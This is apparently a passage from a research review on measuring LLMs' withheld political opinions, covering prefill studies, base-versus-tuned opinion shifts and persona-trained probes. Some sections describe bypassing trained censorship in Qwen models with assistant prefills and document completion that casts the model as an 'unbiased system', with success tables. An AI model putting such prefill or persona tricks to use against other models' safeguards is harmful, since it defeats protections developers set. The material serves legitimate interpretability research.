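Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested how models respond when a prefilled opening contradicts an answer they otherwise give consistently. They wrote 1,527 questions about everyday choices, such as tea or coffee, and asked each in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it chose the same option all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text arguing for one option or the other and recorded whether the model's final answer followed it.

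In all eight models, the odds of departing from the inserted text were 6.5 to 32.4 times as high when it opposed the model's usual preference as when it agreed. But Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from opposing text in its reasoning in only 48.6 per cent of cases. The open-weight models and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed opposing text more often than not, and almost never identified it as inserted when asked. So a prefill can produce an answer that contradicts all seven of the model's earlier choices.

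A model may continue inserted text even when it can identify the text as not its own. When about the first 25 words of the answer were inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 followed them in 28 per cent of cases and then, when asked, correctly said that someone else had written them. In another 12 per cent, it departed from the text but did not identify it as inserted.

How often Claude Opus 4.5 departed from the inserted text also varied by question. In a regression on its answers, the differences between questions had a standard deviation of 1.40 in log-odds, so the odds of resisting were about four times higher on a question one standard deviation above average than on an average one. Some of this variation may reflect how strong each preference is, which would make resistance to an opening that favors one answer a useful graded label. Some may reflect how persuasive the inserted text was on each question,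 a bias that averaging can't remove because it differs between questions.

Wang and colleagues left out politics because a model might reject a prefilled political opening simply as out of character for an assistant. Their results therefore show that prefills can override stable preferences, but not how often they would do so on political questions, such as those about tax. Only 23 of the 75 combinations of model and provider they tried would reliably continue a half-finished reply, but this matters less for probes, because anyone who can save a model's activations can also write the start of its reply.

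### Prefills on censored Chinese models

Casademunt and colleagues also tried prefills on the censored Chinese models from the previous section, whose answers can be checked against facts. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy. Of the 100 lowest-scoring questions, the researchers used 10 to tune their techniques and the other 90 to test them.

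This selection favoured false answers over refusals, because a refusal scored 50 out of 100 and a false answer scored close to 0. As a result, Qwen3-32B refused only 6.4 per cent of the time in the final test. The techniques mostly had to overcome false answers, whereas the usual obstacle with opinion questions is a refusal or a hedge.

The reference facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, which answers these questions without censorship. It answered each question 20 times. GPT-5.2 split the answers into single claims, an embedding model grouped the duplicates, and Gemini 3 Flash checked the remaining claims. A claim also had to appear in at least 3 of the 20 answers. This produced more than 1,500 facts.

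The researchers then collected ten answers per question from Qwen3-32B and from a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Gemini 3 Flash classified each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. It gave each non-refusal an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and marked each reference fact as mentioned, missing or contradicted.

The researchers tried three kinds of prefill. The first, an assistant prefill, reworded the question as the start of a statement, without adding information. The second started a message from the user for the model to complete, on the theory that censorship training acts mainly on the assistant's turn. The third dropped the chat format and had the model continue a document, as a base model would.

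| Model and technique | Honesty score | Facts mentioned (%) | Answers with a false statement (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, baseline | 42.8 | 44.9 | 36.6 | 6.4 |
| 32B, assistant prefill | 53.4 | 52.3 | 29.0 | 2.2 |
| 32B, user-turn prefill | 37.9 | 46.6 | 40.6 | 0.0 |
| 32B, document completion | 62.9 | 53.5 | 16.9 | 5.2 |
| 8B, baseline | 17.2 | 14.1 | 45.4 | 17.6 |
| 8B, assistant prefill | 23.1 | 21.5 | 48.3 | 9.0 |
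| 8B, user-turn prefill | 15.5 | 8.6 | 14.9 | 0.2 |
| 8B, document completion | 34.8 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 5.1 |

Assistant prefills helped both models, but document completion helped more. User-turn prefills lowered both honesty scores. The larger model usually finished the user's message and then wrote a reply, which was still censored. The smaller model wrote very short messages, so it made fewer false statements but also gave fewer facts.

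Some of the other techniques matched or beat the prefills. Worked examples gave Qwen3-32B a score of 66.1, slightly above document completion. On the smaller model, the best technique was further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects. Over ten answers to each question, it raised the share of facts recovered from 26 to 73 per cent. Document completion reached 61 per cent and assistant prefills 37 per cent. Document completion also worked on much larger models, raising the score from 15.3 to 82.6 on DeepSeek-R1 and from 27.1 to 75.6 on the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The researchers did not test assistant prefills on these two models.

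### False statements after a prefill

On the smaller model, the assistant prefill raised the share of responses containing a false statement from 45.4 to 48.3 per cent. The difference is within the margins of error, and it probably comes from the fall in refusals, which contain no facts to get wrong. With the prefill, the share of responses that were not refusals rose from 82.4 to 91.0 per cent. Among those responses, the share containing a false statement barely changed, from about 55 per cent (45.4/82.4) to about 53 per cent (48.3/91.0).

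The researchers asked Qwen3-32B how China had treated the relatives of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate, after he won the prize, and they started the model's reply with a neutral restatement of the question. In the printed examples, the model continued with the official position that the authorities had acted according to law. The censorship therefore can't depend only on the first few tokens.

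The same could happen with opinions. If a company trained a model to hedge on taxes but to endorse a particular policy when pressed, a neutral opening would remove the hedge and produce the endorsement. A researcher might mistake that trained endorsement for an opinion the model had been withholding.

Document completion got better results partly because it changed who the model was writing as. The text contrasted a censored system with an unbiased one and stopped where the unbiased one was about to answer. Casademunt and colleagues found that naming an unbiased system as the speaker was very effective at making the model write as one, so the opening acted as a persona prompt. The completions still contained some false statements, but the model often presented these as what the censored system would say.

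An unbiased speaker is useful for a historical question because their answers are more accurate. For a question about a sugar tax, the model would write its prediction of an unbiased speaker's opinion. That might be the view of a typical economist, or of whoever most often claims to be unbiased in the training text.

### Probes trained on unrelated statements

Casademunt and colleagues also trained linear probes to detect the false answers without using any political examples. They used 306 pairs in which the model's statement was identical, but the instruction before it asked for accurate information in one case and false information in the other. The label therefore came from the instruction, not from whether the statement was true.

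The probes had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on truthful and untruthful answers) of 71.3 per cent on Qwen3-32B and 82.7 per cent on the smaller model. On Qwen3-32B, they flagged 85.7 per cent of untruthful answers but also 43.0 per cent of truthful ones. Asking each model to judge its own answer, presented as another model's, gave a higher balanced accuracy on Qwen3-32B (86.3 per cent) and about the same on the smaller model (83.2 per cent).

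The researchers see the probes' success as evidence that censored models represent whether their own statements are true. But the same probes had AUCs of only 0.606 and 0.527 (0.5 is guessing) on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe that detected truth in general should have done much better, so the researchers' interpretation is less certain. These probes may instead respond to something that censored answers share with instructed falsehoods, such as an evasive or official tone.

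### Facts and opinions

Like the worked examples, the assistant prefills added no facts about the censored topics, so a correct detail such as the house arrest of Liu's wife must come from the model. A prefill can therefore lead the model to produce content that it usually suppresses.

A prefilled answer to a two-option opinion question doesn't establish that the model already held that opinion. The model can't produce a detailed and correct account of an arrest by chance, but it has to pick one of the two tax policies, and a slight push from the opening can decide which. There is also no correct answer to check the choice against. If the model hedges on the plain question and picks the sugar tax after a neutral opening, the label is the same whether the prefill revealed a lean or created one.

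## Answers from the base model

Base models have not been trained to refuse questions. If an assistant refuses a question about whether the state should execute murderers, a researcher can ask the base model it was trained from and use that answer as the label. This method needs no role-play, worked examples or prefill. Base models also spread their probabilities more evenly over the options than tuned models do, which helps a researcher who wants graded labels.

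A label taken from the base model's answer describes the base model rather than the assistant. It reflects the view that the training text suggests, so it can stand in for the assistant's withheld opinion only if later training did not change that opinion.

### Two ways to pair the models

The researcher trains a transferred probe on the base model's activations and answers, then applies its weights w, unchanged, to the tuned model's activations. This assumes that a given direction means the same thing in both models. The assumption is reasonable at the outset because tuning starts from the base model's weights, whereas two models trained separately would share no coordinates.

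Tuning can still break the match. Suppose it adds the same vector m to every activation h. The score becomes

w · (h + m) = w · h + w · m

so every question's score moves by the same amount. The order of the questions survives but the zero point does not. Suppose instead that tuning rotates the relevant direction by 60 degrees, towards an unrelated property that varies just as much. The correlation between the score and the lean then falls from 1 to cos 60°, or 0.5. The researcher can undo the first change by subtracting each model's average activation, but if tuning really did move all the model's opinions to one side, the subtraction removes that as well.

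A cross-labelled probe is trained on the tuned model's activations, with the base model's answers as labels. The two models do not need to share a coordinate system, because the regression fits whichever direction in the tuned model's activations best predicts those answers. The only assumption is that these activations still contain the information needed to predict the answers, which they probably do.

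That makes the design easy to fit but hard to interpret. Suppose the tuned activations have two coordinates, the lean of the training text and the tuned model's own lean, and that the two are uncorrelated across the training questions. The base model's answers follow the first coordinate, so the probe's weights are (1, 0). If the training text favours the death penalty and the tuned model opposes it, the activations are (1, −1) and the probe returns +1. The probe predicts its labels perfectly but gives the opposite of the tuned model's opinion. A transferred probe would make the same mistake, since the base model had no tuned lean for it to learn. Only a comparison with the tuned model's own answers can reveal the error.

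### From base probes to tuned answers

Shrivastava and Holtzman made that comparison for transferred probes. They asked the base versions of their two Gemma models and Yi the same questions, with no special prompt, and trained probes on activations from the same neutral sentence. They then applied these probes to the tuned models' activations and correlated the predictions with the answers they had elicited from the tuned models.

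In all three models, the transferred probes did about as well on many attributes as probes trained on the tuned models themselves. Transfer worked best for countries and was often much worse for political figures and invented names. It was also more reliable for answers elicited with worked examples than with role-play. In many of the failures, the tuned model's own probe had also done badly, so there was little for a transferred probe to match. Failure on invented names is to be expected, because each model may make up its numbers differently.

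Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that tuning suppresses the direct expression of this information but doesn't erase or move it. They connect this to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns all its knowledge in pre-training and that later training mostly teaches format and style. Their result supports part of their conclusion, because a probe could hardly transfer if tuning had scrambled the direction it reads. But the probes transferred only sometimes, so the conclusion is stronger than the result supports.

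The success on countries also includes numbers that nobody had suppressed. The larger tuned Gemma gave every country's population on request and refused only 9.5 per cent of the questions about infant mortality. When developers tune a model, they have no reason to change its information about infant mortality, but they may have several reasons to change its answers about the death penalty.

Shrivastava and Holtzman describe the tuned model's answers as, in effect, the held-out test set, which suggests that the probe had already trained on the base model's answers for the same countries. A ridge probe with more coordinates than items can come close to memorising its labels. If a country's activations barely change in tuning, the probe will return roughly the base answer it memorised, and a high correlation will show that the two models give similar answers. That is useful to know, but it is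 weaker evidence that the probe has found a direction that works on new items. Leaving some countries out of the probe's training on the base model would help show whether it has.

Correlation would also miss a constant shift from tuning, just as it misses one when worked examples push every answer the same way. If tuning lowered every lean by 0.4, the base and tuned leans would still correlate perfectly, but the tuned model would oppose policies that the base model mildly favoured.

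The best evidence for suppression in politics comes from Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, who compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In earlier work, a probe trained on the tuned model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress had found a direction that separated the parties with an AUC of 0.935. Pushing the tuned model's activations along this direction had made it write partisan text and sometimes reverse its stance. Tam scored both models along the same direction on 84 sentence openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be". The base model's scores covered a range of 1.75 and the tuned model's only 0.40. Tam concludes that tuning leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from the output.

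The pushing experiment shows that knowledge of how partisans write survived tuning, but not whether there was a political lean for tuning to suppress. Other results suggest that probes may transfer poorly between the two models. Tam broke the activations down into features, 64 of which are active at a time, and found that on average the models shared only 28.3 per cent of their active features. Five features tied to recognisable policy rhetoric were active on some prompts in the base model but on none in the tuned model, so a probe trained on the base model that relied on them would get no signal from the tuned one. Tam also warns that the base model's scores have no clear partisan meaning, because the probe was trained on the tuned model.

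Even for the tuned model, a score of zero did not correspond to neutral text. Its scores averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, although its text was balanced on every prompt. Tam attributes 68 per cent of this average to a constant inherited from the collection of tweets, and finds that most of the contribution from individual features comes from one that responds to formal, numbered writing.

### Political answers before and after tuning

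Researchers noticed early that tuning could change opinions as well as add refusals. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) scored how closely models' answers to American survey questions matched those of different groups of respondents, leaving out refusals. A score of 1 means the model's answers were distributed exactly like the group's. The table gives the scores for OpenAI's base model davinci and for text-davinci-003, a model tuned on human feedback.

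| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model's answers were closest to those of moderates and people on low incomes, while the tuned model's were closest to those of liberals and people on high incomes. The tuned model's scores are lower for every group, partly because text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 0.99 probability to one option, while people within each real group disagree. However, a tuned model from the company AI21 Labs still matched moderates and the lowest income group best. Santurkar and colleagues had to rely on the vendors' incomplete descriptions of the models, so the models they compared may differ in more than feedback training.

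The base column may not describe opinions at all. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* that base models' answers were close to evenly spread once the order of the options was randomised. A model that answers at random will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. On this account, davinci had no moderate views for tuning to replace, and the liberal lean was new. Labels taken from the base model would miss that lean whether or not davinci held moderate views before tuning.

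More recent comparisons use matched pairs of models and control for the order of the options. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put policy questions from large American election surveys to the base and tuned versions of three models. They placed the answers on a scale where strong Democrats average about −3 for the 2022 questions. On those questions, tuning moved Qwen 2.5 7B towards the Democrats by 3.4 points, Falcon 3 by 2.9 and Llama 3.1 70B by 1.0. On the 2024 questions, the shifts were 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6. All three tuned models ended up near the strong Democrats. The prompts told the models to answer as a voter, so these are positions the models took while playing a role.

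The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the tuned versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. So tuning did more than shift every answer by the same amount, and a researcher who labelled the survey questions with the base models' answers would get the tuned models' side wrong on many of them.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found a larger shift on a different subject. They described disputes between two countries to seven pairs of models and asked which country had acted more justifiably, then which had acted less justifiably, with the countries in both orders. The base Qwen 2.5 was neutral on China, at −0.15 in log-odds. The tuned version scored +2.91, a shift that multiplies the odds of siding with China by about 21. In six of the seven pairs the shift favoured the developer's side, with Western models moving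 against China and most Chinese models towards it. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight, so the evidence that tuning moves these answers is stronger than the evidence that it moves them towards the developer's side. Bladon and Bent also concede that a base model that seems neutral may have a lean that their format doesn't bring out.

Some of this could still be suppression, if tuning only taught the models to hedge. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned base models and tracked their free-text answers during training. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of answering neutrally on immigration rose by 0.38 within about the first tenth of training. That looks like suppression, because neutral replies replaced stances. When they trained the same base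 model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15 while its neutral answers hardly changed. Its probability of opposing immigration must therefore have fallen by about 0.16, which is a change of stance rather than hedging.

Bhatia and colleagues found that 72.3 per cent of WildChat's relevant examples were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive, and the models picked up these stances even though neither dataset was meant to teach politics. In the next stage of training, a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. With the usual datasets, this stage changed stances very little because both replies in a pair tended to take the same side, but pairs built so that the replies disagreed could change them.

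*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) reports that deliberately training models towards left or right views also shifted them on most policy issues. According to *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), the training text need not state the view. None of that paper's 576 test replies appeared word for word in the training material. A researcher who finds no political statements in the tuning data therefore can't conclude that tuning left an opinion unchanged.

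Pre-training still matters. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned content in pre-training data as in post-training data. But the amount of text is a poor guide to its influence, since a small part of one tuning run was enough to cause the WildChat shift. If tuning has changed an opinion, a label from the base model records the opinion from before tuning.

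### Who seems to be writing

A base model's answer also depends on what kind of document it appears to be continuing. For example, a single author is unlikely to have written these four completions from Tam. After "The ACLU fights for", which names an American civil liberties group, the base model continued in the group's own voice and soon produced "We work to ensure". Given the name of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, it produced a statement of the foundation's principles. Another completion described abortion access as "a right, not a privilege", and the fourth stated that Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, would be "a disaster for the American people".

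The probability of an answer is an average over possible authors:

P(favour | opening) = Σ P(author | opening) × P(favour | author, opening)

Suppose only two kinds of author write about executions. Campaigners favour them 10 per cent of the time and writers of angry letters 80 per cent. If the opening of a text is equally likely to come from either, the model gives "favour" a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45. A different opening can change this probability even though each group's views stay the same. An opening in the language of human rights reports might make the author 80 per cent likely to be a campaigner, which lowers the probability to 0.24. An opening that dwells on the victims might make the author 80 per cent likely to be a writer of angry letters, which raises it to 0.66.

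The error differs from question to question because different people write about different policies and even name them differently. The name of a policy is in the activations, so a probe can learn to predict who usually writes about it. To reduce the error, a researcher can ask each question several times, each time after an opening that suggests a different author (an encyclopedia, a survey form, a letter to a newspaper), and average the log-odds. The spread across openings is as informative as the average, because if the label swings from strongly against to strongly in favour, the base model has many authors' opinions on that question and no lean of its own.

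### Answer order and chatbot text

Multiple choice avoids some of the trouble with authors but works badly with base models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 43 models on census questions and found that all of them substantially favoured the answer labelled A, the smaller models most strongly. Tuned models showed this bias about as much as base models. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop a fourth pair of models because the base version of Mistral Nemo chose the first answer on every question. Bladon and Bent found that the base Mistral 7B gave the two permitted letters a combined probability of 0.0004, which is far too low to trust the ratio between them.

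Other tests do show base models faring worse. In Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, the base Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to about 91 per cent of a set of yes-or-no reading questions, half of which should have been "yes". For the tuned version the figure was about 63 per cent. (Both follow from the distances from an even split that they report, 0.41 and 0.13.)

The order of the answer options may distort the zero point between favouring and opposing a policy more than it distorts the ranking of policies. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether recent base models could tell if a text came from a human or an AI. Changing the order of the two answers moved the models' threshold for choosing between them by 0.54 to 3.11 standard deviations, but changed their ability to tell the texts apart by only 0.10 to 0.30. If opinions behave the same way, a base model could rank policies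 sensibly but favour nearly all of them with the options in one order and nearly none with the order reversed.

Averaging over all orders is the usual remedy, and *GYROval* (2026) calls it the only workable one when a researcher sees only the model's text. A base model's probabilities are available, so researchers can also use Bhatt and Ivanova's correction. They average each answer's log-probability over about a hundred questions with equally many correct answers of each kind, then subtract that average from the answer's log-probability on every question. Opinion questions have no correct answers to balance, but asking about every proposal and its reverse serves the same purpose. The researcher has to calculate the correction on the base model itself, because corrections calculated on another model kept most of their benefit in only about 10 per cent of cases.

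Some base models have already learned from assistant-style text. Web text from recent years includes a good deal of chatbot output, some of it hedged, and developers may deliberately add instructions and replies to pre-training. Bladon and Bent suspect this of GLM 4, whose published base version had strong country preferences when the other six base models had almost none. Tuning then weakened GLM 4's preferences, while it strengthened those of the other models. If a base model hedges on the death penalty as an assistant would, its answers already contain some of the assistant behavior that the researcher was trying to avoid.

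### When base labels are defensible

A researcher who wants to know what the training text suggests can use the base model's answers directly as labels, provided they are consistent across different openings and option orders. A reasonable standard is to keep a question only if the base model takes the same side in nine out of ten variations, and to reject the whole model if it often hedges.

To use the labels as evidence of the assistant's withheld opinion, the researcher also has to show that tuning left opinions on the subject roughly where they were. The place to look is the questions that the assistant does answer, chosen to be as close as possible to the ones it declines. If it refuses to discuss the death penalty but will discuss sentencing, parole and prison conditions, the researcher can collect both models' leans on those and fit a line:

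tuned lean = a + b × base lean

If the points scatter widely, the base labels don't reliably predict the assistant's leans, and the researcher should drop them. If the points lie close to a line with a near 0 and b clearly positive, the researcher can defend using the base labels, including their signs. If they lie close to a line but a is far from 0, the labels can rank policies, but their signs are wrong for some questions. For example, with a = −0.4 and b = 0.9, a base lean of +0.3 corresponds to a tuned lean of −0.13.

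The fit can still mislead, because developers may have trained the assistant hardest on the questions it declines. So the researcher should elicit answers to a sample of the declined questions, for instance with a neutral prefill, and check whether they fall near the same line. If they don't, the researcher should not use the base labels for those questions, however well they fit the others.

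## Persona prompts with known political positions

A base model writes as whatever author the opening of a text suggests. A researcher can instead name an author whose politics are on record. If the prompt makes a model write as a particular US senator, the researcher can take the label from the senator's voting record, without having to ask the model for an opinion or work around a refusal.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, trained probes this way, and several later projects built on their method. The labels are precise, and wording can't distort them because they don't come from the model. But they describe the senator named in the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence of the model's own opinion.

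### Scores from roll-call votes

The label is the lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists estimate from recorded votes in Congress. Nourji (2026) explains in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* that the method assumes members who usually vote together are close in ideology. It searches for the positions that best reproduce those votes.

Suppose three members vote on ten bills. Ann and Bob disagree on one bill, Bob and Carl on seven, and Ann and Carl on eight. If Ann is placed at 0 on a line, Bob at 1 and Carl at 8, the distance between each pair equals the number of bills they disagree on. The real method fits a statistical model to the votes of every member and gives each a score from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). It also estimates a second dimension for other divisions, such as regional ones, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Nourji used that dimension.

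The score summarises votes on every subject, so it doesn't give a member's view of any one policy. Two members who score −0.3 may disagree about the death penalty. It also measures votes, not convictions, so a member who reluctantly follows the party line gets the same score as one who believes in it.

### A probe for every attention head

Kim and colleagues used all 552 people with scores for the 116th Congress, which sat from 2019 to 2021. They asked the model to generate a statement by each person, and added a short prefill to this persona prompt by starting the reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". They saved the activations at the end of the prefill, before the model wrote any of the statement. The label is the person's score, so it is the same whether the model would have gone on to write a convincing statement, a caricature or a refusal.

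Kim and colleagues trained a separate ridge probe on the output of each attention head. These models have 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. Each head separately gathers information from other tokens and outputs a vector of 128 numbers. The team trained each probe on half the lawmakers, tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. Each half has 276 lawmakers, more than the 128 coordinates, so the choice of the ridge penalty λ made little difference. For Llama 2, the best head's rank correlation with the true scores stayed between 0.82 and 0.85 for every λ they tried from 0 to 1,000.

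The best single heads reached 0.854 on Llama 2 7B, 0.846 on Mistral 7B and 0.861 on Vicuna 7B. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised these to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether a linear relationship was enough by replacing the linear probes with small neural networks. The networks scored 0.855, 0.838 and 0.872, which was slightly better than the linear probes on Vicuna, almost the same on Llama 2 and slightly worse on Mistral.

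Another check tested whether 1,024 heads hold so much information that some probe could fit almost any label. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, the correlation fell to about 0.15, roughly what the best of 1,024 useless probes would reach by chance. They also replaced each score y with y³, which keeps the order but changes the spacing. The rank correlation hardly changed, but on Llama 2 the share of variation explained fell from 0.82 to 0.61. This suggests the activations follow the original spacing better than the distorted one.

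Finally, they used sin(10y), which scrambles the order of the scores, and the correlation on Llama 2 fell to 0.55. That is still well above chance, possibly because the parties remain distinguishable after scrambling. Scores of −0.4 and 0.5, roughly typical of Democrats and Republicans, become 0.76 and −0.96.

### How much of the correlation is party

A probe could score well on lawmakers by recognising their parties. Suppose the two parties are equal in size and do not overlap, and rank everyone from 0 to 1. The average rank is 0.25 in one party and 0.75 in the other. A probe that separates the parties perfectly but orders the members of each at random has an expected rank correlation of

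variance between parties / total variance = 0.0625 / 0.0833 = 0.75

If it also orders the members within each party with a correlation of r, the total is 0.75 + 0.25r. Llama 2's 0.870 then implies an r of about 0.48, Mistral's 0.864 about 0.46 and Vicuna's 0.885 about 0.54. So the probes probably do distinguish moderates from hardliners, but much less well than the headline figures suggest. (The real parties in that Congress were close to equal in size, but the probes may misplace some members, so these are rough estimates.)

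The difference between a person's party and their opinions matters for studying withheld opinions, because a model can represent that someone is a Republican without representing any position on the death penalty or any other issue.

### Labels from outside Congress

Because the scores are public, Kim and colleagues considered that the models might have memorised them. To test this, they applied the same probes, without retraining, to 400 news outlets. The labels came from Ad Fontes Media, where panels of at least three analysts (one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning) rate articles for political slant. The prompt asked for a statement from a news source, and the reply began with the outlet's name and "reported that". The correlations between the probes' predictions and the Ad Fontes ratings were 0.798 for Llama 2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna.

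A memorised list of lawmakers' scores could not produce that result. But outlets, like lawmakers, have public reputations, and the probes may have learned to infer political reputation from a name. They did less well outside the United States. On 411 political parties from around the world, the Llama 2 probe's correlation was only 0.531. It exceeded 0.84 for New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but was negative for some countries.

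Nourji then trained new probes on labels from the European Parliament. The labels are scores for the 695 members who sat between 1999 and 2004, and they come from the same family of voting models. The table gives the correlation for the best head in each case.

| Labels and prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th Congress | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| Three Congresses, 1999–2005 | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
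| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| 116th Congress, name-reversal prompt | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

The age of the data can't explain most of the gap, because American lawmakers from the same years were nearly as easy to predict as recent ones. Nourji suggests the gap arises because English text mentions most European members less often, left and right in Brussels may not match the American axis, and the members come from 15 countries. The European Parliament also has several political groups, so a probe can't predict members' positions well just by telling two parties apart.

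The usefulness of a persona label therefore depends on how much the model has learned about the person. If it has learned nothing about a Portuguese member's politics, the label is still correct for the member but doesn't correspond to anything in the activations.

### Names and faces

The last row of the table comes from a control with no persona. Nourji asked the models to reverse the letters of each American lawmaker's name and output nothing else, a task that doesn't call for speaking as the lawmaker. Nourji then trained probes to predict the lawmakers' real DW-NOMINATE scores from the activations. The probes still reached correlations of 0.682 to 0.771, compared with close to zero for shuffled scores.

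A probe would get 0.75 from party alone, by the arithmetic above, so much of the result for personas could come from recognising a name. But the political prompt added between 0.08 and 0.20, depending on the model. The ranking of heads by how well they predicted American scores also correlated more strongly with the ranking for the European Parliament (0.85 to 0.92) than with the ranking for the name-reversal task (0.48 to 0.62). Nourji trained the control probes separately, so the experiment shows that the information is available without a persona, but not that the persona probes rely on it.

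In the thesis *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) reports a similar result for pictures. Zhang trained probes on Kim and colleagues' text prompts and applied them to Qwen3-VL, which processes images as well as text. Zhang gave the model official portraits of 550 members of Congress and asked it to describe each one in a sentence. The average probe score over each portrait correlated with the member's DW-NOMINATE score at 0.54. For 1,367 pictures that members had posted on Twitter, the correlation between each member's average probe score and their DW-NOMINATE score was 0.58. Zhang accepts that the model may simply have recognised some of the faces.

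A probe trained on personas can respond to a politician who is mentioned in the input but isn't speaking. This could cause errors on opinion questions. If a question about a sentencing bill names its sponsor, a conservative senator, the probe's score may move to the right because of the name, whatever the model's view of the bill.

### Four axes instead of one

DW-NOMINATE's first dimension puts every disagreement on one line, but an opponent of the death penalty may be a socialist or a libertarian who distrusts the state. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses four axes instead of one.

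| Axis | Left end | Right end | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | 3, including taxes |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | 4, including immigration |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | 5, including guns and abortion |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | 5, including religion |

Their dataset has about 10,000 statements on these 17 topics, each labeled with the side it takes on its own axis. They learned a separate direction for each axis in eight open models, using three methods. The first trains a logistic-regression probe, the second subtracts the average activations of the right-leaning statements from those of the left-leaning ones, and the third finds the direction along which matched pairs of statements differ most.

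Hu and colleagues wanted to avoid confusions like one they found in a layer of Llama 3 8B, where the activations for right-leaning statements about markets overlapped with those for left-leaning statements about liberty. A probe trained on a single left-right axis has to separate these groups, although the model represents them as similar. The researchers report that their separate directions remove such confusions and also work on statements unlike those in the training data.

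Labeling statements instead of personas solves one problem, since a statement needs no famous author and name recognition can't supply the answer. But the label still isn't the model's opinion. A probe can correctly classify "The state must punish murder with death" as authoritarian whether or not the model agrees with it.

### Personas that a model refuses

Kim and colleagues didn't need the model to answer as the lawmaker, but Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) did need answers in *Beyond the Surface*, so the model could refuse. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B 126 two-option political questions under nine conditions. Each model answered as itself, as a liberal and as a conservative, and in each role it was given no argument, a liberal argument or a conservative argument. They coded liberal answers as 1, conservative answers as 0 and refusals as null responses.

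The answers depended more on the persona than on the arguments. Gemma adopted both personas readily, but Llama often refused to answer as a conservative. Its refusal rate reached 22 per cent on LGBTQ+ rights and 16 per cent on traditional values and gender roles, but was at most 1 per cent on healthcare and poverty.

Refusals skew the training examples, as other dropped questions do. If Llama answers as a conservative on poverty but refuses on gay marriage, most of the remaining conservative examples will be economic, and a probe trained on them will learn economic conservatism.

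Kabir and colleagues argue that Llama refuses because it lacks the concepts it would need, not because of a safety rule. They use "ideological depth" to mean that a model follows political instructions without refusing and has many political features in its activations. They counted features with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. An average statement activated about 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama.

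That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper describes these features as political, but the count includes every feature that a political statement activated, whatever the feature represents. The two autoencoders also came from different projects, and the one for Llama was trained on the base model.

A more direct test set 71 of Gemma's most political features to zero. Its refusal rate rose from at most 3 per cent on any topic to as much as 17 per cent. The damaged model mostly gave generic safety responses, but it sometimes failed to follow instructions. This shows that removing features can cause refusals in Gemma, but not that missing features cause them in Llama, where a developer's training against certain statements would produce the same pattern. Only the training explanation would mean that Llama has a conservative position that it could voice but withholds.

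### A tendency to agree

Reversed questions are meant to remove the effect of a model's tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. When the labels come from a persona's answers, the persona can also change that tendency. The invented figures below show the percentage of replies agreeing that the state should abolish the death penalty, and the percentage agreeing that it should keep it.

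| Persona | Abolish | Keep | Average agreement | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Democrat | 75 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Republican | 35 | 85 | 60 | −25 |

Both personas raise the average agreement. The last column removes this effect, and there the two personas are equally far from the middle. Judged by the first question alone, the Democratic persona would seem to favour abolition strongly (35 points above the model with no persona) and the Republican persona would seem to oppose it only slightly (5 points below).

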